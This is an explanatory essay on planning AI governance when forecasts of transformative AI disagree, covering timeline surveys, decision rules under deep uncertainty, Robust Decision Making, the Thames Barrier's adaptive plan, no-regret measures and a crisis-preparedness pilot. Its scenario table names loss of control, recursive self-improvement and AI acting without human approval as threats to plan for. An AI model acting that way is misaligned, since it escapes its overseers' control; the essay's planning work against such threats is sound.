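# AI governance and safety measures that work across timeline scenarios

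## Why look for AI policies that do not depend on a date?

AI governance is the effort to steer how people build and use artificial intelligence through laws, company rules, technical standards and agreements between states. Much of it concerns systems that nobody has built yet, especially transformative AI, which would change the world on the scale of the industrial revolution. Some well-informed people expect transformative AI within two years and others after 2050, so a government that wants to prepare has to write laws, train inspectors and fund laboratories without knowing when it will arrive. This uncertainty has led to interest in policies that do not depend on a date, either because they help whenever the technology arrives or because they take effect only when a system shows a specified ability.

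A timeline is a person's probability distribution over when transformative AI will arrive. People often reduce it to the median, the year by which they think arrival is as likely as not. The words "short" and "long" mean little without years attached. In *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord cites the policy researcher Helen Toner's observation that before ChatGPT, a short timeline meant something like 10 to 20 years, which is what many defenders of long timelines now expect.

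A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. A capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something specific, such as break into a computer network or talk an amateur through a dangerous laboratory procedure. Time horizon is a measure from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. It is the length of software task that a model completes about half the time, where length is METR's estimate of how long the task takes a skilled person. A model with a two-hour horizon may need much less than two hours to do a two-hour task. METR also reports a stricter version that requires 80% success, which gives a shorter horizon for the same model.

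### How far apart the forecasts are

The median expert forecast for artificial general intelligence (AGI) is still around mid-century, at least on a demanding definition. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports an April and May 2026 survey of AI specialists and "superforecasters", people with strong records at predicting events. The survey defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost of the human. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median year was 2047.

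The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts something narrower, the automation of AI research, because its members expect the rest to follow quickly. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An AI company with an Automated Coder would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In August the group reported little further change. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will likely arrive during 2027. At that point, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They also put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35 to 65%.

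METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) influenced Lifland and colleagues most. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), METR spent 11 weeks on the investigation and estimated that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Lifland and colleagues calculated from this that AI was speeding up Anthropic's progress by a factor of about 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the probability of a speed-up that large by November at under 4%. They suggest several reasons why the model was wrong but don't settle on one.

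This evidence calls for caution. Anthropic redacted most of the material that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors, and METR adds that much of that material had more than one plausible reading. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks the group moved in the right direction but puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. The technology writer Ramez Naam is more sceptical, arguing in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks favour clear-cut work over the mess of a real job because they need tasks that a machine can mark. By his account, the length of real tasks that AI completes with 80% success inside OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than either *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's chart would predict. The two sides rely partly on different companies, since Naam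 uses data from OpenAI and Google because Anthropic has not released comparable data, while the November revision leans on Anthropic.

Ord reports that the average forecast of the time until AGI on Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions, shrank from about 50 years to about 5 within a five-year window. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* criticizes the Metaculus definition of AGI as too strict in some ways and too loose in others. The definition includes robotics, which lags behind, but leaves out long independent projects and new scientific insight, so a system could satisfy it and still be unable to do most remote jobs. Metaculus forecasters also seem to be unusually interested in AI.

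Leaders of AI companies have mostly named early dates. Ord quotes Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, as saying in January 2025 that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things would most likely come in 2026 or 2027, and a month later that it would almost certainly come by 2030. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives Anthropic some credit for making a prediction, but says the prediction could be more precise and is unlikely to come true. OpenAI is working towards an AI researcher by March 2028, according to The Indian Express, but that is a goal, not a forecast.

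Much of the disagreement about when advanced AI will arrive is about words rather than the future. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report whose first draft large language models wrote under human direction, cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The second target includes the time an economy takes to adopt the machines, but adoption probably doesn't explain the whole 69-year gap.

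Forecasts differ widely even when their targets are similar. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI is fairly close to the AI Futures Project's AI that can automate all white-collar work. The Institute's panel gave figures that imply roughly a 20% chance of the first by 2039 (80% times 25%, treating the medians as if they belonged to one person), while the AI Futures Project gives a 35 to 65% chance of the second before 2028. The comparison is not exact, because the panel answered before METR's assessment came out and the AI Futures Project assumes that nobody deliberately slows things down, but neither point seems large enough to explain the difference. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

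Track records help a little. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. Experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. In one example, the Forecasting Research Institute asked survey respondents for the longest 80% time horizon any model would reach by the end of 2026, and the median answers were between 3 and 4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. This is a reason to give the panel's later dates less weight than its size and care would suggest. It is weak evidence about the 2040s, though, because forecasters can underestimate progress on next year's benchmarks and still be right that the last stretch will be hard.

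### Why a single date serves policy badly

A single forecast year hides how uncertain the forecaster is. Ord gives the example of the distribution Kokotajlo held earlier in 2026 for when AI would be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The distribution peaked in 2028, but Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. The median was 2030, and the 80% interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. The probability was 28% for the current US presidential term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after and 24% for everything later. By Kokotajlo's own estimates, a planner who prepared only for the most likely term would have had about a two in three chance of being wrong.

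Forecasts also change. Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic all moved their dates later during 2025, and Kokotajlo and Lifland then moved theirs earlier in 2026, according to *a visualization of changing agi timelines* (2026). Zvi quotes Lifland saying that METR's report moved his median for a Superhuman AI Researcher from about 2030 to 2027, a change that took less time than most parliaments would need to pass a bill.

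Moreover, the date depends on policy. The AI Futures Project now makes its forecasts conditional on development going as fast as is technically feasible. If governments or companies choose to slow down, the forecast no longer applies, so a government cannot treat the date as fixed when deciding how much to slow development. A named year can also pass without incident. Ord expects some loss of credibility in 2027, because many people mistook an illustrative scenario for a precise prediction and may dismiss its authors when the year ends quietly.

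None of this justifies picking whichever credible date is most convenient. Ord compares an official who does so to a mayor who hears that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year, but carries on as normal because the experts also find it credible that it won't. Waiting for the experts to agree is not safe either. Ord thinks the uncertainty is unlikely to clear until the events are upon us, so officials who wait would probably be left with only the bluntest responses.

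The argument is strong for anything slow to build, such as a trained inspectorate, but weaker for measures that a government can adopt in weeks and for rules that early drafters are likely to get wrong. In those cases, waiting gives the government more information. For example, the data from inside companies that Naam relies on did not exist a few years ago. But a government that waits should be able to name the information it is waiting for and what it will do when that information arrives. It would then nearly have a policy with a trigger, an observable condition that starts a planned response.

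### Predict, then act

Decision theorists call the usual way of planning "predict, then act". Analysts first decide what the future will probably be like, and the planner then picks the policy that does best given that prediction. If p(s) is the probability of scenario s and V(a, s) is the value of policy a in that scenario, the planner chooses the a that maximizes Σ p(s)·V(a, s). Planning around a single date is the crude case in which one scenario gets a probability of 1.

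Lifland and colleagues reason partly in this way. They write that if a Superhuman AI Researcher is coming in 2027, it is urgent to pause frontier development or slow it substantially, because companies are not on track to make such a system safe. Someone who accepts Naam's figures no longer has that reason to hurry. The policy dispute then becomes a dispute about forecasts, which lasts as long as the forecasters disagree.

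Using the whole distribution is better than using one year, and it is roughly what Ord recommends when he urges governments to hedge against early arrival. But it requires someone to supply the probabilities p(s). When the parties do not know these probabilities, or cannot agree on them, on how the world works, or on how to value outcomes, they face deep uncertainty, and the formula has no agreed inputs. Ord suggests that one could do a lot worse than to blend the views of three well-known forecasters. That is sensible, but someone still has to decide how much weight to give each forecaster, and that decision is also a forecast.

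The alternative is to start with a policy, test it against many futures without first ranking them by likelihood, find those in which it fails badly, and change it until the failures are tolerable. Success then means small regret (the shortfall against the best policy available in a given scenario) or robustness (acceptable performance in many scenarios). Zvi applies the same test to AI plans. He considers a plan bad if it assumes the world has time beyond 2027, or if it assumes the crucial events happen in 2027 and has no fallback if they come later. Sarma and colleagues point to defence planning, where officials prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability. These officials choose scenarios that are plausible, consequential and underprepared for, though deciding which are plausible still takes some judgment about likelihood.

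### Three families of design

Policies that aim to do without a date fall into three groups, and many real proposals mix them.

Some measures are useful in every scenario. One example is public funding for testing AI models outside the companies that make them, which Sarma and colleagues recommend. If transformative AI comes in 2028, the government can consult testers who do not work for those companies. If it comes in 2045, the testers will have years of practice and a long record of results for comparison. They will have had work to do throughout, since leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release. A measure is called no-regret when its benefits exceed its costs in every scenario the planner considers, so the label depends on which scenarios the planner includes.

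Other policies are adaptive, meaning they state in advance what officials will monitor and how the policy will change in response. A government might, for instance, keep a modest retraining fund and commit to doubling it if surveys show that AI is displacing workers beyond a stated rate. Sarma and colleagues also propose triggers for national planning. Under their proposal, planners should revise any plans that assume advanced AI will arrive late if AI systems can complete software projects of several weeks on their own, or if they substantially automate more than half of AI research. The METR episode shows that the second trigger would be awkward to use because companies hold the evidence. Anthropic had let outsiders in but still kept most of the best evidence from the public.

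A third approach ties duties to what a model can do instead of to a date. For example, a company might promise, or a law might require, that once a model can give an amateur real help in making a biological weapon, the developer must have specified safeguards in place before releasing it, or else stop. This is an if-then commitment, and the level of ability that triggers it is a capability threshold. A company lists its thresholds and the safeguards attached to them in a document called a frontier safety framework. Unlike the retraining fund, which commits a government to respond to changes in the labour market, this kind of duty commits a developer to respond to changes in its model's abilities.

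None of these examples includes a year, but timing still affects how well they work. Testers need time to train, retraining workers takes longer than laying them off, and safeguards can take longer to build than the model that needs them. Sarma and colleagues concede that if the laboratory leaders who expect AGI within one to four years are right, much of the preparation they recommend may come too late. It is therefore unclear whether designs like these remove the need for a forecast or move it somewhere less visible, such as the list of scenarios or the guess about how much warning a trigger will give.

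## How can a choice be made when nobody agrees on the odds?

Deep uncertainty differs from the risk in roulette, where nobody knows where the ball will land but everybody can work out the odds. The economist Frank Knight distinguished calculable risk from incalculable uncertainty in 1921. The modern term "deep uncertainty" also covers disputes about causes and values, so people can face it even when they agree on the odds.

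AI policy involves disagreement of all these kinds. People disagree about timelines and about how much AI will speed up its own development, and they also want different things from AI. Two people could agree on every forecast and still disagree about whether to slow development by five years, because one fears human extinction above all and the other fears a delay to new medicines.

Planners often cope by picking an assumption and then forgetting that they picked it. Most forecasts of Channel Tunnel traffic left out competition from low-cost airlines and the price cuts that ferry companies would make in response. Twenty years after the tunnel opened in 1994, it still carried fewer passengers than predicted.

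### From war games to flood plans

The methods for choosing under deep uncertainty grew out of an argument about combat simulations at RAND, an American research institute. In April 1982 Argentine forces landed on the Falkland Islands, and a British task force set off on a voyage of about two months to retake them. Sceptics at RAND challenged the simulations' supporters to predict how the war would go. The supporters declined, saying the models were meant to provide insight, not predictions. The sceptics questioned the value of insight from a model whose predictions nobody trusted.

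Steven Bankes argued in 1993 that analysts can use exploratory models, running them many times to find out what would follow from different assumptions, without claiming that any one run is correct. He distinguished these from models that combine all the known facts into a substitute for the real world, which need checking against reality before anyone relies on them. In 2003, Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Bankes published *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, which used exploratory modeling as the basis for a long-term policy method now known as Robust Decision Making. Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, still argues that seeking predictions can be counterproductive, and sometimes dangerous, on problems like climate change.

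Dutch water planners came to similar ideas by another route. In 2006 the Netherlands received new national climate scenarios, and planners had to update every strategy that relied on the old ones. The government wanted a way of planning that would not need redoing each time the forecasts changed. In 2013 Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues published a method for this, dynamic adaptive policy pathways, which maps out sequences of measures and the conditions for moving from one to the next. The handbook *Decision Making Under Deep Uncertainty* (Marchau, Walker and colleagues, 2019) brought the American and Dutch methods together. *Lessons from a decade of adaptive pathways studies for climate adaptation* (Haasnoot, Di Fant and colleagues, 2024) reviews ten years of work with the pathways method.

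### Four decision rules and one table

These methods borrow from much older, simple rules for choosing without agreed odds. To see how the older rules work, suppose a government considers a short timeline, in which transformative AI arrives in 2030, and a long one, in which it arrives in 2050. The government can impose strict rules now, wait, or "prepare and trigger", which means training inspectors and drafting the rules now but imposing them only when a model shows a stated capability.

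The losses below are hypothetical, and their units stand for whatever mix of harm, cost and lost benefit the government cares about. A policy's regret in a scenario is its loss minus the smallest loss that any of the three policies would produce in that scenario.

| Policy | Loss, short timeline (2030) | Loss, long timeline (2050) | Regret, short | Regret, long | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
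| Strict rules now | 40 | 40 | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Wait | 120 | 0 | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Prepare and trigger | 60 | 10 | 20 | 10 | 20 |

A policy's **expected loss** is its average loss weighted by probability. If p is the probability of the short timeline, this is p times the policy's first number plus (1 − p) times its second. That comes to 40 for strict rules, 120p for waiting, and 10 + 50p for prepare and trigger. At p = 0.5 the expected losses are 40, 60 and 35, so prepare and trigger does best. At p = 0.8 they are 40, 96 and 50, so strict rules do best. At p = 0.1 they are 40, 12 and 15, so waiting does best. Three ministers who agree on every number in the table can therefore prefer three different policies because they disagree about p.

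One way around the dispute, dating back to the mathematician Laplace, is to give every scenario equal weight, which here means p = 0.5. But equal weighting is still a forecast, and that forecast changes if somebody splits the long timeline into two scenarios.

**Minimax**, a rule from the statistician Abraham Wald, uses no probabilities and picks the policy whose worst loss is smallest. The worst losses are 40, 120 and 60, so minimax picks strict rules now. Only the worst case affects the choice. If prepare and trigger had a loss of 41 on the short timeline and 0 on the long one, minimax would still pick strict rules, which have a loss of 40 on both.

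**Minimax regret**, which Leonard Savage proposed, picks the policy whose largest regret is smallest. A policy's regret is how much worse it does than the best policy in the same scenario. Strict rules have a regret of 0 on the short timeline, where they are the best policy, and 40 on the long timeline, where waiting has no losses. Waiting has a regret of 80 on the short timeline. Prepare and trigger is not the best policy in either scenario, but its regret is never more than 20, so minimax regret picks it.

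**Satisficing** means setting a standard and accepting any policy that meets it. If the government will tolerate a loss of up to 60 in either scenario, strict rules passes, and so does prepare and trigger. With a limit of 50 only strict rules passes, and with a limit of 30 no policy does. If the standard is a regret of at most 25, only prepare and trigger passes. When there are many scenarios, a planner can instead choose the policy that meets the standard in as many of them as possible, as analysts who use Robust Decision Making commonly do.

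The rules give different answers even for a table this small, so choosing a rule is part of the decision. Someone who fears the worst case will lean towards minimax, and someone who expects criticism afterwards may prefer to limit regret. Critics of minimax regret point out that a policy's regret depends on which other policies are on the list. Any choice from the table also minimises expected loss for some range of p, even if the chooser never specifies p.

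### Robust Decision Making

Real decisions have far more than two possible futures, and planners don't start with a table of how each policy would do in each one. In Robust Decision Making, analysts build that table by computer, then study where each policy does badly. In an early application, Robalino and Lempert (2000) examined whether governments that tax carbon should also subsidise low-carbon technology.

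The analysts and decision-makers first agree on what the analysis will include. RAND sorts these elements into four groups: uncertainties outside the planner's control (X), levers the planner can pull (L), relationships that connect them (R), and measures of success (M). In the carbon study, the levers gave four candidate policies: do nothing, tax only, subsidise only, or do both. The measures were world economic output and emissions in the middle of the century. Each policy also had rules for changing it. The tax rose every year but returned to its starting level in a recession. The subsidy ended once the new technology had won a set share of the market or had clearly failed to.

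Next the analysts run every policy through many simulated futures. Robalino and Lempert's model had 30 uncertain inputs, such as how quickly new technologies get cheaper and how much damage a warmer climate does. They took a plausible range for each input from published research and threw out any combination that could not reproduce the previous fifty years of growth and energy use. From the rest they selected 1,611 futures that were as different from one another as possible. Mid-century emissions varied between them by up to a factor of ten.

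The next step is to find the conditions in which each policy fails. Statistical software searches the thousands of results for a short description of the bad cases, something like "this policy misses its goal when costs fall slowly and climate damage is high". Analysts call this scenario discovery. The scenarios come from the policy's failures instead of from somebody's guess about the future. The carbon study predates the software, so it used simpler methods to identify the five inputs that mattered most. Doing nothing and subsidising alone were consistently worse than the other two policies. A tax alone did best when new technologies spread easily and climate damage was small, and combining a tax with subsidies did best almost everywhere else.

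When the analysts compared the remaining policies, the combination was never more than slightly worse than the tax alone, and where it was better, it was often much better. People who disagreed about the climate could therefore settle on the combination, unless they were quite sure that technologies would spread easily or that damage would be small.

In the last step, the analysts revise the policy to fix the failures they have found, often by adding a trigger, and then test it again. Robalino and Lempert also used an algorithm to search for futures that would overturn their conclusion. It ran for most of the time they spent writing the paper and found none.

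The loss table gives an example of a failure condition. Prepare and trigger has a loss of 60 on the short timeline only if the rules come into force reasonably soon after the trigger. If they come late, the loss is a larger number, L, and the policy's regret on that timeline is L − 40. Once L passes 80, this regret exceeds 40, the largest regret of strict rules, so strict rules become the minimax regret choice. It would help the government to know how slow its response could be before the loss reached 80. If the limit is six months and its inspectors need a year, it should hire the inspectors earlier or set the trigger lower.

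This improves the argument, because ministers can look up how long their last few regulations took to come into force, while no such record exists for the arrival of transformative AI. But it still requires a forecast, since the loss depends on how quickly AI improves after the trigger. The ranges in the carbon study were also judgments about what is plausible, even though nobody put a probability on any one future. A policy that changes itself over decades also depends on later legislatures keeping the rules an earlier one wrote, and the study did not examine whether they would.

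### Adaptive pathways and the Thames

Pathway planners start by asking at what point the present policy would stop meeting its goals, which they call an adaptation tipping point. A dyke, for example, might cope with half a metre of sea-level rise but fail at a metre, whatever the climate forecasts are. The planners use scenarios only afterwards, to estimate when the sea might reach that level.

Planners use the tipping points to draw a map, rather like a metro map, in which each line is a measure and each station is a chance to change to another. They also choose signposts to monitor and the values that will trigger the next measure. A trigger has to come early enough to plan and build that measure before the tipping point, so a new dyke that takes 20 years needs a trigger at least 20 years ahead.

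London's flood defences are a working example. The Thames Barrier, a row of movable gates that closes against high tides, and its associated defences protect over 1.4 million people, according to the University of Southampton's *Thames Estuary report highlights changes over decade* (2021). The Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England, and its partners published a plan for the estuary in 2012. The agency's ten-year review, *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021), describes the plan as a series of possible pathways with a framework for deciding when to switch between them.

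The barrier's tipping point depends on how often the gates close. According to the Environment Agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier*, if they close too often, engineers cannot maintain them to the required standard and they become less reliable. As the sea rises, the barrier will have to close for ordinary high tides as well as storms. The next step on the pathway is to raise the river walls upstream, so that the Agency can let higher tides through and close the gates less often.

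Raising the walls only delays the need for larger changes. Climate London's *An adaptation pathway in action* (2021) groups the larger options into four: improving the existing barrier, adding flood storage, building a new barrier, or building a barrier with locks. A barrier with locks could close as often as necessary, because boats could pass through while the gates were shut and a second set of gates would act as a backup. The Environment Agency now lists seven options but has not yet chosen one.

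Reviewers follow ten indicators, which range from sea level and river flows to the people and property on the floodplain. The Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* records that the first full update of the plan brought the deadline for adapting the upstream defences forward by 15 years, to 2050, and the deadline for choosing the barrier's successor forward from 2050 to 2040. The Agency kept every option for the successor open. New evidence changed the timetable without forcing anyone to start again, which is what the Dutch planners had wanted in 2006.

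The Environment Agency's *Taking an adaptive approach* still sets dates for the plan, with a successor chosen by 2040 and the work finished by 2070, which leaves 30 years to build it. Those dates rest on climate projections, the higher of which has the sea level in the estuary rising by up to 1.15 metres by 2100. So the planners still need a forecast, but if it is wrong and they notice early enough, they can change the schedule and keep the strategy.

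The planners may have noticed too late that the Thames Barrier needs replacing. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that it might need replacing between 2050 and 2060, according to a Russian summary, 72news.ru's *Лондон решил досрочно возвести новую дамбу от наводнений*. Unnamed officials apparently said that heavy use had worn out the structure and interfered with repairs. If they are right, a choice made in 2040 would leave 10 to 20 years for a job the plan gives 30, so the Agency would have to choose sooner or build faster. The report is second-hand and the officials are anonymous, so it is weak evidence about the barrier, but it shows how an adaptive plan can fail by following the wrong signpost or by responding to the right one too slowly.

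AI policy would be a much harder case, because forecasts of AI can move by years in a few months and companies keep much of the best evidence to themselves, whereas sea level rises slowly and anyone can measure it. But one lesson from the Dutch work carries over well. In 2015 Haasnoot and other researchers warned against using the harm itself as a signpost. Severe floods are so rare that counting them reveals a trend far too late, and planners do better to watch what causes them. By the same reasoning, AI disasters would be a poor trigger for government action, and tests of what models can do would probably give earlier warning.

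### How far the methods have reached AI

So far, these methods have mostly been proposed for AI rather than used, with a few small pilots, including a capability-planning exercise, and very few working models. Some of the proposals borrow only the general principles. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) argues that regulators face deep uncertainty about AI and a constant shortage of information. It recommends giving them the resources to act early and scale up, writing rules that respond quickly to changing conditions, and setting risk thresholds that allow for how complex systems behave. This advice is sensible, but it would not help a regulator choose between two particular rules.

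Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, recommends Robust Decision Making. He acknowledges that AI companies already use triggers, but objects that each company's triggers cover only its own models and treat each hazard separately. No one has planned for a cyberattack that disables a biology laboratory's safety systems, for example. He proposes a public registry of scenarios, for which AI companies, cloud providers, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would each file a plan stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. Officials would look for gaps and conflicts between the plans, and a company might post a bond that it would lose if it failed to act on its own trigger.

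Mengesha's case for sharing the plans rests partly on laboratory games about climate change. When players did not know where a catastrophic threshold lay, cooperation collapsed, even among people who wanted to cooperate and understood the stakes. He thinks AI developers are in the same position, since they can see neither the danger point nor one another's intentions. The registry would help them see one another's intentions, but not the danger point. It would list policies that somebody could then test, but would not run simulations itself. Mengesha expects companies to resist, because a vague plan leaves them more room to bargain with regulators and rivals.

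*Decision-Making under Deep Uncertainty*, a series of articles on the Effective Altruism Forum, introduces the simulation methods to AI governance researchers and applies them in its second article. The series is still far from a model that a ministry could use.

An AI model of this kind would need all four of RAND's ingredients. The uncertainties would include when AI starts to automate research, how much that speeds up progress, how many developers are close behind the leader, and whether dangerous abilities show up in tests before people can misuse them. The levers might be the trigger level, the strictness of the rules that follow, and the testing budget. Several measures of success would be better than one, because a single loss figure like those in the table combines lives, growth and the concentration of power, and people disagree about how to weigh these against each other.

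The relationships would be the hardest part. The AI Futures Project has a model of how quickly AI might improve as it takes over research, and an analyst could run it thousands of times with different settings. But a policy model also has to represent how companies and governments respond. Strict rules might slow the leading company, push its work abroad, or encourage it to hide its test results. There is little data on any of this. Robalino and Lempert could reject futures that did not fit fifty years of economic history, but measurements like METR's time horizons go back only to 2019, and nobody has observed the arrival of transformative AI.

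The ranges would therefore come mainly from opinion, and they would have to be broad. The AI Futures Project inferred from METR's assessment of Anthropic that a speed-up had occurred, although the group's own model had earlier rated it very unlikely. Analysts who had simulated only the likely futures would have left out the one that seems to have happened. But very broad ranges also cause a problem. With enough strange futures, every policy fails in at least one of them, and the planner has to decide which failures to ignore, which is hard without some idea of how likely they are.

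A government does not have to wait for such a model. Pathway planners usually estimate their tipping points from expert judgment first and use computers later. Planners for AI could start by identifying what an AI system would have to be able to do to defeat each safeguard already in use. For instance, a rule that people must review all AI-written code stops working when AI writes more code than the reviewers can read. The reviewers could roughly estimate that amount, and a company could measure how close it was getting, without either predicting the year it would get there.

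## Which AI measures are worth taking whenever advanced AI arrives?

Before a government settles on any trigger, it can look for no-regret measures, whose benefits exceed their costs in every scenario. This test uses no probabilities, so people who disagree about timelines can in principle apply it together. AI policy proposals repeatedly include six candidates: technical expertise in government, the capacity to evaluate models, incident reporting, security for model weights, crisis roles assigned in advance, and safety research.

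### The case for each candidate

CNAS (2025), a Washington national security think tank, points out that a handful of companies hold most of the technical knowledge of advanced AI. If transformative AI arrives in 2028, a government without its own specialists will have to rely on those companies to interpret test results. If it arrives in 2050, the specialists will have done useful work in the meantime on ordinary matters such as export controls and the risks of AI in banking. In August 2026 the Institute for Progress, another US think tank, urged Congress to give at least $84 million a year to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests AI models. Bullock (2026), a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, notes that Britain's AI Security Institute gets ten times as much funding as its American counterpart.

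Evaluation capacity is similarly useful at any speed of AI progress, but tests become outdated. In 2020, when researchers introduced MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, the language model GPT-3 scored about 43%, against roughly 90% for human experts. Three years later GPT-4 scored 86.4%, and the exam soon became less useful for distinguishing the best models. Sarma and colleagues therefore want governments and philanthropists to pay people outside the AI companies to continue writing new tests and to keep some of them secret.

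Incident reporting lets officials learn of failures early if advanced AI arrives soon, and build up a long record of them if it arrives later. According to Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, would require developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, including those involving models used only inside the company. But reporting rules can fail if they define incidents badly. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* explains that the Act's definition of a serious incident fits frontier models poorly and can exclude incidents that cause no physical damage. The European Commission has tried to fill the gap with guidelines that also count serious cybersecurity breaches.

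A model's weights are the numbers a company sets through training, and anyone who copies them has the model and can remove its safeguards. *Beyond Corporate Promises*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the most advanced American models as currently vulnerable to theft by the Chinese Communist Party. Better security would therefore protect today's models, regardless of how AI develops later.

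Assigning crisis roles in advance takes little more than officials' time. Fist and colleagues propose making the US Department of Commerce the lead on frontier AI, with the health, cybersecurity and finance agencies managing risks in their own fields. This would settle who is in charge of what, which the agencies might otherwise argue about during an emergency. Having these roles in place would help with an AI-assisted cyberattack next year or with transformative AI in 2050.

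Safety research aims to make models behave as intended and to check that they do. Its results accumulate, so an early start is especially useful if advanced AI is a long way off. If it arrives soon, people will have only the research finished by then. Some branches are tiny. Fist and colleagues report that, even on some optimistic counts, barely 50 people work on ways for rival states to verify what the other side is doing with its AI chips.

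### RAND's division of policies

Sarma and colleagues sort policies by how much their value depends on a timeline. They class investments as robust if they expect them to be useful whether transformative AI arrives in 2030, in 2050 or through a technique unlike today's. For governments, these are technical expertise, the ability to evaluate systems, ways of tracking what AI can do, and forums for international coordination. For companies, they are safety research and evaluation. These skills and institutions don't depend on a particular type of model. Timeline-contingent policies make sense only if a particular timeline is right. Aggressive near-term safety requirements make sense if transformative AI arrives soon, say in the early 2030s, while waiting to see what happens to jobs makes sense if it arrives later.

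Some policies belong partly in each group. Sarma and colleagues think that governments can wait for observed job losses before expanding support for workers, but that building a system to deliver the support takes years of legislative and administrative work. So the payments depend on the timeline, while the system that makes them is closer to robust. They also advise governments to assume the shorter of the plausible timelines when planning for security, because being caught unprepared would be far worse than building test facilities too early. This is reasonable, but it relies on a view about timelines, which the scheme was meant to avoid.

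Sarma and colleagues argue for this division but did not test it by scoring individual policies against scenarios. Language models drafted most of the RAND text, including this argument, under human direction. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) proposes a framework for public bodies that should remain usable whether AI progress slows, continues or accelerates. Xavier did not score policies against scenarios either, and he acknowledges that he has not tested the framework.

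### A pilot that scored government capabilities

In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) tried scoring government capabilities with a method from defence and homeland security. A capability here is something a government can do in a crisis, such as cutting off a deployed model. The five researchers, who worked in a programme run by Arcadia Impact, collected crisis scenarios, listed capabilities and rated how each one would perform in each scenario.

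A careless choice of scenarios can bias such an exercise. Of the 15 scenarios that US officials used in the 2000s to plan for national emergencies, 12 involved terrorism, which skewed the resulting list of capabilities. To limit this bias, the team decided how its scenarios would vary before collecting them. For each of four threats, it chose three questions with two possible answers each, then looked for a scenario to fit each of the eight combinations. When several fit, it chose the most severe.

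| Threat | The three questions that vary |
|---|---|
| Loss of control over AI | Do few or many actors have the AI? Is the harm tangible? Has AI begun to improve itself recursively? |
| Concentration of power | Does somebody intend the outcome? Does the actor have authority to use the AI this way? Does the AI act without human approval? |
| AI and biology | Does somebody intend the outcome? Does the actor have authority? Do few or many actors have the AI? |
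| AI and cyberattacks | Does somebody intend the outcome? Do few or many actors have the AI? Does the AI act without human approval? |

A full set would contain 32 scenarios. The paper reports 28 in one place and 29 in another, so some combinations have no scenario.

The list has 65 capabilities, each pairing a function with a target, such as "contain" with "deployment". For every scenario, raters first put each capability through three yes-or-no gates. A capability is applicable if the scenario creates a need for it, deployable if a competent government could improvise it in time, and necessary if the response would fail without it. The raters then scored it from 1 to 3 on effectiveness (E) and on externalities (X), the harm the government's own action does to others. They also graded the severity of most scenarios from 1 to 3, where 3 means existential.

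Rating was so time-consuming that the team covered only 13 of the 65 capabilities, each rated at most twice. A capability's "no-regret" score was the share of scenarios in which it was applicable, at least partly effective (E ≥ 2) and free of the worst externalities (X ≤ 2). Mobilising institutions and joint international action scored highest. They also led under most of the other rules the team tried, including one that counted only cases where nothing could replace the capability. The exception was a rule that counted only decisive capabilities (E = 3). Mobilising institutions was often useful but rarely decisive, qualifying under that rule in just 4% of scenarios, while containing a deployed model qualified in 32%, the highest share.

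This score is looser than the usual meaning of no-regret. A capability can rank first without helping in every scenario, and its financial cost hardly lowers its score, because purely financial costs are rated as low on the externalities scale.

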